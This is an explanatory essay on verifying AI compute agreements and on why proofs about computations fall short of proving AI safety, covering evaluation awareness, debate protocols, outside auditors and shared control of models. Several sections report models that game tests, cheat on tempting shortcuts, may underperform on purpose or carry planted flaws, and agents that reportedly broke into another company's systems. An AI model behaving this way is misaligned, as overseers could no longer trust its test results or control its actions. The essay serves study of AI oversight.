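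| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | A secret project may have few and loyal staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie without detection |
| Intelligence | States spy on each other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The sensors can reveal undeclared work in a known building. If a data centre draws enough power for 10,000 busy chips but declares work for only 7,000, the operator has to explain the difference. To find an unknown building, a state mainly needs informants, spies and satellites.

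Several layers can fail for the same reason. For example, a government could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews by using a few loyal people and threatening their families. Baker and colleagues describe the staff-based layers as the quickest to set up but can't say how well they would work. They expect that states could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

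*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews other ways to find hidden computers. Infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared data centre, but power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. A register of advanced chips, like the supply monitoring that Shavit proposed, is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make them in 2023. But a country that builds its own plants could leave chips off the register, and a developer could spread a training run over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that spreading a run this way will lose little efficiency, so they want inspections to cover both small and large data centres.

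### Building the checks into the chips

Harack and colleagues are more willing than Cankaya to use secure chips. In one of their two approaches, the enclaves in existing AI chips produce commitments to the code and data they process. In the other, network equipment produces commitments to all the traffic, as in Cankaya's system. In both, the operator later encrypts the data and sends it to a neutral data centre, which the two states build and guard together. Computers there check the data against the commitments and run the verifier's secret tests.

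A single neutral site is easier to guard than a sealed room in every data centre, but operators have to send their secrets to it. Cankaya's proposal keeps them in the operator's building, where a leak would be easier to contain. Harack and colleagues suggest running both of their approaches at once, so that an attacker would have to defeat both the chip maker's protections and the network equipment.

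Harack and colleagues published their report in July 2025, before researchers published the TEE.fail attack on enclaves. The report already assumed that both states would inspect and continuously monitor the hardware to prevent physical attacks. TEE.fail made it clear that the enclave approach needs this inspection and monitoring.

James Petrie, Nora Ammann, David Dalrymple and colleagues have proposed chips with stronger protection, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. As Ansari describes them, each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. This processor could count the chip's operations, record hashes of the training data, and stop if there is no valid licence. If someone opened the enclosure, it would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip.

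FlexHEGs could give much finer control than network taps, and they could confirm that certain operations did not happen. But both states would have to trust the second processor, which brings back the problem that nuclear scientists couldn't solve. An open-source design would help, though neither state could easily confirm that the factory had followed it. Harack and colleagues note that the known ways to examine the entire structure of an advanced chip would destroy it.

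Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for readiness and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. Physical inspections, power monitoring and export controls are ready now. FlexHEGs, counters built into chips and cryptographic proofs of training need more research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years to get it into wide enough use. If they had started in 2026, they would finish between about 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case a few manufacturers could no longer impose the new design on everyone.

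Ansari's 20 mechanisms don't include a network tap like the one Cankaya proposes, so these delays don't apply to Cankaya's system. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install equipment outside the chips within several months of focused effort. That looks optimistic, since several parts Cankaya's system needs don't exist yet.

Ansari also argues that a treaty doesn't need tamper-proof chips. A state with an advanced laboratory could probably open and alter a chip, but it couldn't do this to thousands of chips without leaving evidence for inspectors. Sabotage at the factory is a greater danger, because one change could affect every chip in a production run.

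### The dispute over Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a narrower check in its Plan A. Verifiers would confirm that monitored chips are running existing models and not training new ones. The group optimistically estimates that as little as 0.1% of the world's AI computing would escape monitoring. A state could still train models on the unmonitored chips, so slowing training on the monitored ones by much more than a factor of 1,000 would achieve little.

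Plan A would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips. During training, racks have to exchange updates to the whole model, but to answer prompts they need to exchange little more than text. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes per second, sending an update to a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours.

Developers may find ways to train with much less communication. Ansari cites research that cut the required bandwidth by a factor of 100, and a training run that synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. With a hundredth of the data, the 28 hours would fall to 17 minutes, which would fit easily between two synchronisations, so the limit might barely slow training. But developers have used such methods mainly for models with up to about 10 billion parameters, and the methods may work less well for much larger ones.

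Plan A would also wipe the racks regularly to erase the results of any secret training. The verifier fills all the memory with random data, then requests random pieces of it with a tight time limit. A rack that had kept something else in memory couldn't return every piece in time. Cankaya expects wiping to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, but hours for their solid-state drives. Wiping the drives every day would therefore waste much of the data centre's time, unless the operator kept them outside the monitored racks.

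Finally, Plan A has the verifier's own computers repeat a sample of the work. Critics worry that these computers would leak trade secrets and private messages, a danger that Cankaya's gateway is meant to reduce. The verifier also has to decide whether a program it has successfully repeated was training a model. An approved list of programs and weights settles this, but the operator then needs permission for every new version. The two states could instead require that anyone can reproduce each answer from fixed weights, a few megabytes of input and a limited amount of computing. Training would break this rule because each step has to start from the weights that the previous step changed.

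A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the leak, since the verifier would never handle the data. Plan A describes such proofs as too computationally demanding, but Cankaya's figures suggest that random sampling could make them practical. Using zkLLM's speed for a model with 13 billion parameters, he calculates that 100 of the 200,000 chips, making only proofs, would produce about 11,000 a day. If no proof failed that day, this would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules. That limit would still allow nearly 5 million forbidden requests a day. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take ten times as many chips.

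Systems such as Sable are much faster, but they still need a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Nobody has found an efficient way to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding inside a cryptographic proof.

### Prototypes

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. Amodo is working on a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' method for checking a model's answers against a trusted copy. The firm is also studying memory wipes and power measurements.

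Cankaya lists several parts that are still missing. Researchers have built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, but they used a reprogrammable switch, and a treaty would probably need one with fixed circuits. It is also unclear whether splitters will work reliably on the fastest links in a data centre, which carry training traffic.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results even when unfavourable. These tests should expose many weaknesses, but a hostile state would have more time and money. Cankaya acknowledges that such a state could build a copy of the whole system, practise in secret, and attack the real one only after finding a method that worked reliably.

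## Why does a proof about a computation not show that an AI system is safe?

Even if two states could check every computation in each other's data centres, they would still have to decide which ones to allow. Suppose they agree that a developer may release a model once the model has passed a safety test. The test has 1,000 requests for help with making biological weapons, and a model passes if it refuses at least 990. A developer announces that its model refused 996 and may therefore be released.

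This conclusion depends on six links:

1. The developer tested the same weights that it will release.
2. The agreed test ran on those weights.
3. The model refused 996 of the requests.
4. The test covers the danger.
5. The model behaves the same way outside the test.
6. The pass mark of 990 is high enough.

Protocols can secure the first three. The developer commits to the weights, and an enclave or a proof of inference shows that the committed model gave the recorded answers to the agreed requests. With a few more equations, the proof can also cover the number of refusals, if a fixed rule defines a refusal.

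The other three are not statements about a specified computation. A prover needs a program, its inputs and its output, but whether the test covers the danger depends on requests its designers may never have thought of. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a system for auditing AI with zero-knowledge proofs. They describe the proofs as evidence about "well-defined computational statements", which an auditor still has to compare with the law. Baker and colleagues likewise note that a state could verify a limit on training operations without knowing whether the limit reduces the risk. The specification gap is this difference between the precise statement a protocol checks and the property people care about.

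A model can pass the test and still answer 1% of the dangerous requests. If an attacker keeps rephrasing a request and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, he is more likely than not to succeed within 69 attempts. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much the answer would help him, what he could find elsewhere, and how much everyone else benefits from the model.

### No agreed definition of safety

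Nobody has stated exactly what it means for a chatbot to be safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One doctor might tell a worried parent how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous for a child, while another might hesitate because the person asking might not be a parent. The rule could instead forbid advice that the model believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs.

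Developers therefore test something simpler, such as whether a model refuses every request on a fixed list. A model could get a perfect score by memorising the list, or by refusing everything, including questions from vaccine researchers.

### Too many situations to test

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, so any test covers only a tiny sample. A sample can still support a statistical claim if future cases resemble it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This evidence is fairly weak, because a car that fails exactly that often has a 37% chance of passing the same test. For 95% confidence, the car would need to cover about three million miles without needing its driver.

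People who attack a model don't choose their requests at random. Evaluators examined ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Outside evaluators often have much less time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the non-profit SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra for dangerous biological capabilities. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a standard stating that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

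Someone might also hide a flaw on purpose. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some kinds of flaw that no efficient inspection will find.

### Harm happens outside the computation

A proof of inference links an input to an output, but harm depends on how people use the output. If a model describes a flaw in a bank's software, the bank's engineers can fix it, unless a thief reads the description first and exploits it. The computation is the same in both cases, so no proof about it can show which will happen. A person could also split a dangerous project into twenty harmless-looking questions and ask several models.

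The world can also change after the test. Once other drivers get used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the safety record from the first million miles would then be out of date.

Evaluators described similar limits to NPR in September 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that test results are informative much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said results get less accurate as evaluators move from single models to larger systems and groups of agents. But Conrad Stosz of the research group Transluce considered evaluations among the best evidence the industry has.

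### Models that recognise a test

In the emissions scandal of 2015, Volkswagen's cars ran software that behaved differently in tests than on the road. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that an AI model could deceive an auditor in the same way. A language model may do so even if nobody programmed it to, because it can often tell from the text that it is being tested. By 2025, several research groups had reported this ability, called evaluation awareness.

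Evaluation awareness has since become more common. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from showing almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes experiments on 37 open models and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

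Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming tasks. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned an evaluation in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real tasks.

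The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. A confusing scenario could have led to both the wrong guess and the failure, so this doesn't prove that one caused the other. The researchers also matched the tests to the real tasks only approximately.

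Other models do behave better when they know about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work, which took a few days and covered one task, very tentative. The models were also told about the test, which is different from finding out for themselves.

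A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model could do this when tested for dangerous abilities, to improve its chances of release. A cryptographic proof of the low score would still be valid, even though the score would understate the model's abilities.

More realistic tests help, and Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts. But OpenAI found that a scenario that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (an AI system's hidden pursuit of its own goals), argues that testing the finished model won't be enough and wants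 outsiders to examine the training process and earlier versions of the model too. Cryptographic commitments made during training could show that these versions are genuine, but the outsiders would still have to interpret what they found.

More encouragingly, Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue long-term goals beyond those tasks.

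### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to replace reliance on tests with a mathematical guarantee. They compare AI to early bridge building, in which about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Their approach, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A warehouse robot is a simple example:

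1. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. Suppose the robot can see 10 metres ahead, takes half a second to react, and slows by 2 metres per second every second when it brakes. The obstacles don't move.
2. A safety specification says which outcomes are acceptable. Here, the robot must never hit anything while it is moving.
3. A verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. At 5 metres per second, the robot travels 2.5 metres before it brakes and 6.25 metres while braking, or 8.75 metres in total. A speed limit of 5 metres per second is therefore enough.

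The proof covers every arrangement of obstacles, including untested ones. It holds however the robot chooses its route, so even a neural network that nobody understands could steer it, as long as a simpler program enforces the speed limit. But if a wet floor halves the braking power, the robot needs 15 metres to stop and hits the shelf, even though the proof is still correct.

Human behaviour is much harder to model than a floor. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing everything people might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. If people in the warehouse might walk towards the robot at up to 2 metres per second, its speed limit falls to about 3.7 metres per second. For a chatbot, the list would have to include using harmless information to do harm, and it might be that only a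 system that never answered would meet the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee can allow for errors in the world model, in reply to the possible objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees safety with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To guarantee 99%, the chance of error at each step would have to be about one in 100,000. A guarantee that accounts for model error can therefore weaken quickly over a long task.

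They also argue that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which means that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the verifier has to rule out every plan that would work and a dangerous system needs only one. The verifier also needs a world model that people can check, but the system's knowledge of the world may be spread over billions of weights that nobody can read.

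Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The warehouse's owner can read the assumption about braking and fit a sensor that stops the robot when the floor is wet. A tester who has only run the robot on dry floors may not realise they are making that assumption.

### Letting two models argue

Debate doesn't require anyone to define good behaviour in advance. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, drawing on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks a powerful prover.

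Ordinary interactive proofs need a precisely defined computation. In the sumcheck example, the original sum used only zeros and ones, but Bob could still calculate *f*(10, 2) himself at the end because *f* was a formula. Nobody has a formula for whether a scientific study is flawed, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle, a box that answers questions but can't be opened. The main theorems about proofs with a single prover fail when a computation uses an oracle, but two competing provers can overcome this problem.

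In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong and an honest Bob can find it, while if every step is right, Bob has no error to point to. According to the theorem, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is. An honest debater also needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

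People don't always agree, so another version lets the oracle give uncertain answers. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because of its methods. She estimates that 75% of human raters would call the study flawed. If Bob challenges this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

Under the published protocol's formula, settling one challenge takes about 20 million ratings even in an easy case. A practical version could probably manage with far fewer, because proofs of this kind often use much larger constants than necessary. A more basic difficulty is that the number of ratings grows with the square of how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in the raters' opinions. If a contract is acceptable only when all 10,000 of its clauses are acceptable, the conclusion is so sensitive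 that the method would save nothing.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that people could in principle have checked the whole argument themselves. It doesn't guarantee that those people would be right. If careful readers would approve a plan with a dangerous side effect that none of them noticed, the debate would also end in approval. Debate narrows the specification gap by replacing a fixed list of rules with what people would approve after long reflection, but it still depends on their judgement.

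### What happened to debate after 2023

If Alice doesn't have to write out every step, she can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that Bob can't find the false one, even if he knows there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob estimate the probability of each subclaim instead. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is too high or too low. If she has hidden a bug in a long program so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give all her claims low probabilities, and she can't show where he is wrong.

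This protection makes it harder to win with some correct arguments. If an argument has 100 independent steps and Bob gives each a 99% probability of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct is only 37%. The protocol works only for arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences in probability. When no such argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim, which is safer than accepting it.

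*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the judge has to read only 33 bits of a debate about a computation with roughly a billion logic gates. The judge needs 30 bits to find the disputed gate and three to check its inputs and output. But this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the function being computed is fully specified.

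*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions whether the two debaters will have equal abilities and whether one will be honest. Two copies of the same model may also share a blind spot, like servers that run the same faulty software. The paper shows that a single prover is enough if changing a small fraction of the human judgements would not change the conclusion, because the verifier can then check a random sample. No such method works for every computation. This one would suit an average of many reviewers' opinions better than a search for one fatal flaw.

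Experiments have given mixed results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. A critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. But in early trials the critic won nearly every debate by writing very long arguments, so the researchers had to limit its word count.

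*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but random guessing would have scored 50%. Debate sometimes made AI judges more accurate and sometimes less, which is a problem for developers who hope to use debate without human judges.

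### Where the specification is complete

In mathematics, an exact statement can be all that people want to know. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an untrustworthy AI wrote it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used Lean to check their theorem about uncertain judges, and they advise readers who are unsure of the constants to trust the Lean version. An early version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, which came from the definition of a stable argument. Lean would probably have rejected the faulty proof, but people would still have had to choose a new definition.

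Programs can have complete specifications too, though it is easy to leave something out. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, and can often write them for ordinary software and for AI with a narrow task.

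A verified component can limit what an AI system does even if nobody understands the system. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills through a small program that blocks any payment above £500. Engineers can prove that this program never lets a larger payment through, whatever the agent requests and even if it behaves differently in tests than in real use. The proof does not rule out a hundred payments of £499, or the agent persuading an employee to make a larger payment for it.

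## Which AI oversight roles could be handed to a protocol?

Engineers can prove that the bill-paying program works because "above £500" has an exact meaning. Few jobs in AI oversight can be defined that exactly, but many include a part that can. For example, an auditor judging whether a model is dangerous first has to know which model the developer is running.

### The outside auditor

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised that month to give evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, but in most of the United States evaluators get whatever access the company agrees to.

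That access varies a lot. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms for six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic announced their arrival on 15 October. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. They can't see customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers or, normally, the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

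OpenAI signed narrower agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. Transluce will have six weeks. None of the four organisations is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

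Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who pointed out that none of the evaluating organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

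Evaluators and developers agree more about the form of an assessment. Apollo Research's principles, published on 30 September, centre on specific claims that an evaluator tests and reports on publicly. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI's principles from the same month call for evaluators and developers to agree on scope and access before testing and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Under these principles, assessors would control their findings, while the company could protect sensitive information.

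### What an auditor could check by protocol

A protocol could help establish which model the evaluators tested, which records they saw, and whether the records were complete. Suppose METR wants to examine a training run in which a model makes ten million attempts at various tasks. During the run, the developer numbers each attempt, adds its hash to a Merkle tree, and sends METR the root every hour. When METR later asks for attempt 4,218,007, the developer can't alter it or pretend it never happened.

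The developer could still leave an attempt out of the tree from the start. To catch this, METR could compare the tree with the amount of computing the run used. If billing records show a million chip-hours and the recorded attempts account for only 930,000, the developer has to explain the other 70,000. Cloud companies already keep such records, but a developer with its own data centre would supply both sets of figures. Ansari notes that the EU, US and UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

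Good records could also let evaluators publish more. Apollo may not publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for three days. If the developer had made an hourly cryptographic commitment to the system's log, the log would show the gap, and Apollo could report it without relying on the engineer's word.

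Commitments could also make redactions visible. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents in July and August 2026 and found several vulnerabilities. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

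Evaluators could cryptographically commit to each paragraph of a full report and publish the Merkle root of those commitments. The public version would show a commitment wherever the AI company had removed a paragraph. Readers would see how many paragraphs were missing, and a court could later confirm that a paragraph produced in evidence was the original. The company would first have to agree to this in its contract with the evaluator.

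Judging whether evidence supports a conclusion is harder to hand to a protocol. METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and the way it divided up the questions. A cryptographic proof that Anthropic had added up the answers correctly would not have fixed these problems.

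### Who pays the auditor?

Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

Financial ties make this worse. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which also helps Anthropic sell AI tools to businesses. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is funding Accenture's evaluation work directly, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter arguing that evaluators should have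 no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. The paper proposes that AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each of the largest companies would pay about $10 million to $50 million.

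A protocol could let everyone check that the fund had drawn an assessor at random from its list, but people would still have to decide who belongs on the list. An evaluator who expects to need a developer's cooperation again next year also has a reason to be lenient, regardless of who pays.

### Sharing control of a model

A developer can usually decide alone to release a model's weights, deploy a model or start a training run. Threshold signatures could require several people to approve such a decision. The private key exists only as shares, and a fixed number of keyholders can sign together without assembling it.

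The small numbers from the earlier examples are enough to show how. The private key is 7, the public key is 13, and three keyholders have the shares 10, 2 and 5, from the line 7 + 3*x* modulo 11. Any two of them can approve a release:

1. Keyholders 1 and 2 pick the random numbers 4 and 5. They publish 2⁴ and 2⁵ modulo 23, which are 16 and 9. The product of these leaves 6.
2. They hash this 6 together with the public key and the release order, which contains the hash of the model's weights. Suppose the result is a challenge of 3.
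3. Doubling the first share and subtracting the second would give the private key, since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. Each keyholder applies only their own part of this sum. Keyholder 1 sends 4 + 3 × 2 × 10 = 64, or 9, and Keyholder 2 sends 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, or 10.
4. The two responses add up to 19, or 8 modulo 11. Anyone can check that 2⁸ equals 6 × 13³ modulo 23, since both leave 3.

Real schemes use far larger numbers and prevent a keyholder from choosing a random number after seeing the other keyholders' numbers. Companies that store cryptocurrency already use threshold signatures, but Allen and colleagues found that mainstream AI developers had not yet seriously adopted decentralised governance.

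A signature has no effect unless machines are built not to run without it. For deployment, servers could be set up to load only models whose hashes the keyholders had signed. For training, the chips themselves would have to check for signatures. Ansari describes a design in which small security blocks spread across a chip let it do a limited amount of work before it needs a new licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Keyholders could sign the licences jointly. However, Ansari cites researchers who found no working prototype of any such on-chip mechanism.

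The developer can protect the weights by encrypting them and splitting the decryption key among several keyholders. But running the model requires decrypting the weights, and whoever controls the server could copy them, so the keyholders should send their shares only to an enclave. The developer might also have kept a copy from before the encryption, so shared control would have to begin during training, on hardware that never writes out unencrypted weights. The keyholders can't recall a copy that has already leaked.

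Requiring more signatures from a fixed group of keyholders makes it harder for dishonest keyholders to release a model, but it also makes a release easier to block. If five of seven keyholders have to sign, any three can block a release. If four have to sign, blocking takes four, but four dishonest keyholders can release the model.

Wrongly blocking a model's release is usually less harmful than wrongly blocking its shutdown, which could be disastrous. The servers could therefore require five new signatures every week to keep running the model, so that any three keyholders could stop it by refusing to sign. However, those three could also misuse this power, for example by shutting down a hospital's AI service to get their way in an unrelated dispute.

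Suppose two rival companies train a model together, and each holds one share of the key that decrypts its weights. Cleve's theorem suggests that they can't be sure of exchanging the shares fairly, so one company could end up able to decrypt the weights while the other can't. An enclave that receives both shares could solve this, unless its host cuts off one of the companies.

Keyholders who all work for the developer may follow the same manager's orders. Independent keyholders still have to know what they are signing, which the signers at Bybit did not. Each could calculate the hash of the model's weights on their own computer, but would still need an evaluator to tell them whether the model was safe to release.

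### The developer's own record

Developers also keep most of the records that outsiders use to judge them. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests and listed the revisions in a change log. This was good practice, but OpenAI decides what the change log contains. An older report that OpenAI co-wrote recommended audit trails for safety-critical AI and more sharing of incidents.

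A public append-only log could hold four kinds of entry:

- Model versions: commitments to the weights, standing instructions and safeguards, with the dates when the developer used them.
- Evaluations: a commitment to the test plan before the test, and the result by a deadline.
- Safety commitments: the full text, and every later change.
- Incidents: a short public notice within a fixed time, with a commitment to a longer account for regulators.

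Independent witnesses would sign the log's roots, as they could for certificate logs. For the evaluations, *Audit Cards* (2025) suggests six kinds of context to report, including who the auditor was, what access they had and who reviewed the work. Committing to the plans in advance would prevent developers from secretly choosing which registered tests to report. If a developer registered ten tests and published one result, everyone would see that nine were missing.

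Certificate logs led to action because four conditions held together, and a log of this kind would meet them only in part.

The log would be fairly complete for models that customers use, because their software could refuse answers from an unlogged version, much as Apple's phones do. Nothing comparable would force a developer to log internal models or incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If he is right, a log that listed only the break-in would omit 79 incidents and still pass every cryptographic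 check.

Rivals, journalists and evaluators would have reasons to read the log, but few people could tell that an entry about a biology test was wrong. Google, by contrast, could recognise a false certificate because its own name was on it. The developer would also have to publish cryptographic commitments in place of dangerous details, which would hide those details from readers.

A log would show some clear rule violations, such as a missing test result. Broken safety commitments are harder to identify. A log would have preserved the exact wording of Altman's promise of "employee-like access", but people would still have to decide how much OpenAI could withhold before breaking it.

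The condition furthest from being met is a way to punish the developer as quickly as browser makers can reject a certificate authority. Cloud companies and large customers could refuse to use models from a developer with an incomplete log, but they would have to give up products they want. A lawsuit like California's can lead to penalties, though probably not for years.

### The AI model as the trusted party

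Suppose two developers each discover a way to make models hide their reasoning. They want to know whether they have found the same technique, but neither wants to reveal its own. Multiparty computation doesn't help much, because nobody can write a circuit that recognises "the same technique", and using it to run a language model that compares them takes minutes per token.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a capable AI model could act as the trusted third party. Both developers would agree on a model, its instructions and the outputs it may give. They would submit their descriptions privately, and the model would answer "same" or "different" and keep nothing afterwards. Shumailov and colleagues report that this approach can already solve some simple, classic cryptography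 problems.

A capable model could supply some of the insight that Szabo thought no protocol could replace, so this proposal covers part of the auditor's work that the other protocols do not. For example, an auditor could ask the model whether two companies' confidential incident reports describe the same failure.

The developers would have to trust more than they do in ordinary multiparty computation. An enclave could show that the agreed model ran and that the software around it saved nothing, but not that the model understood the question. One developer might add a sentence to its description that tricks the model into answering "different", and whoever trained the model might have planted a hidden flaw that favours them.

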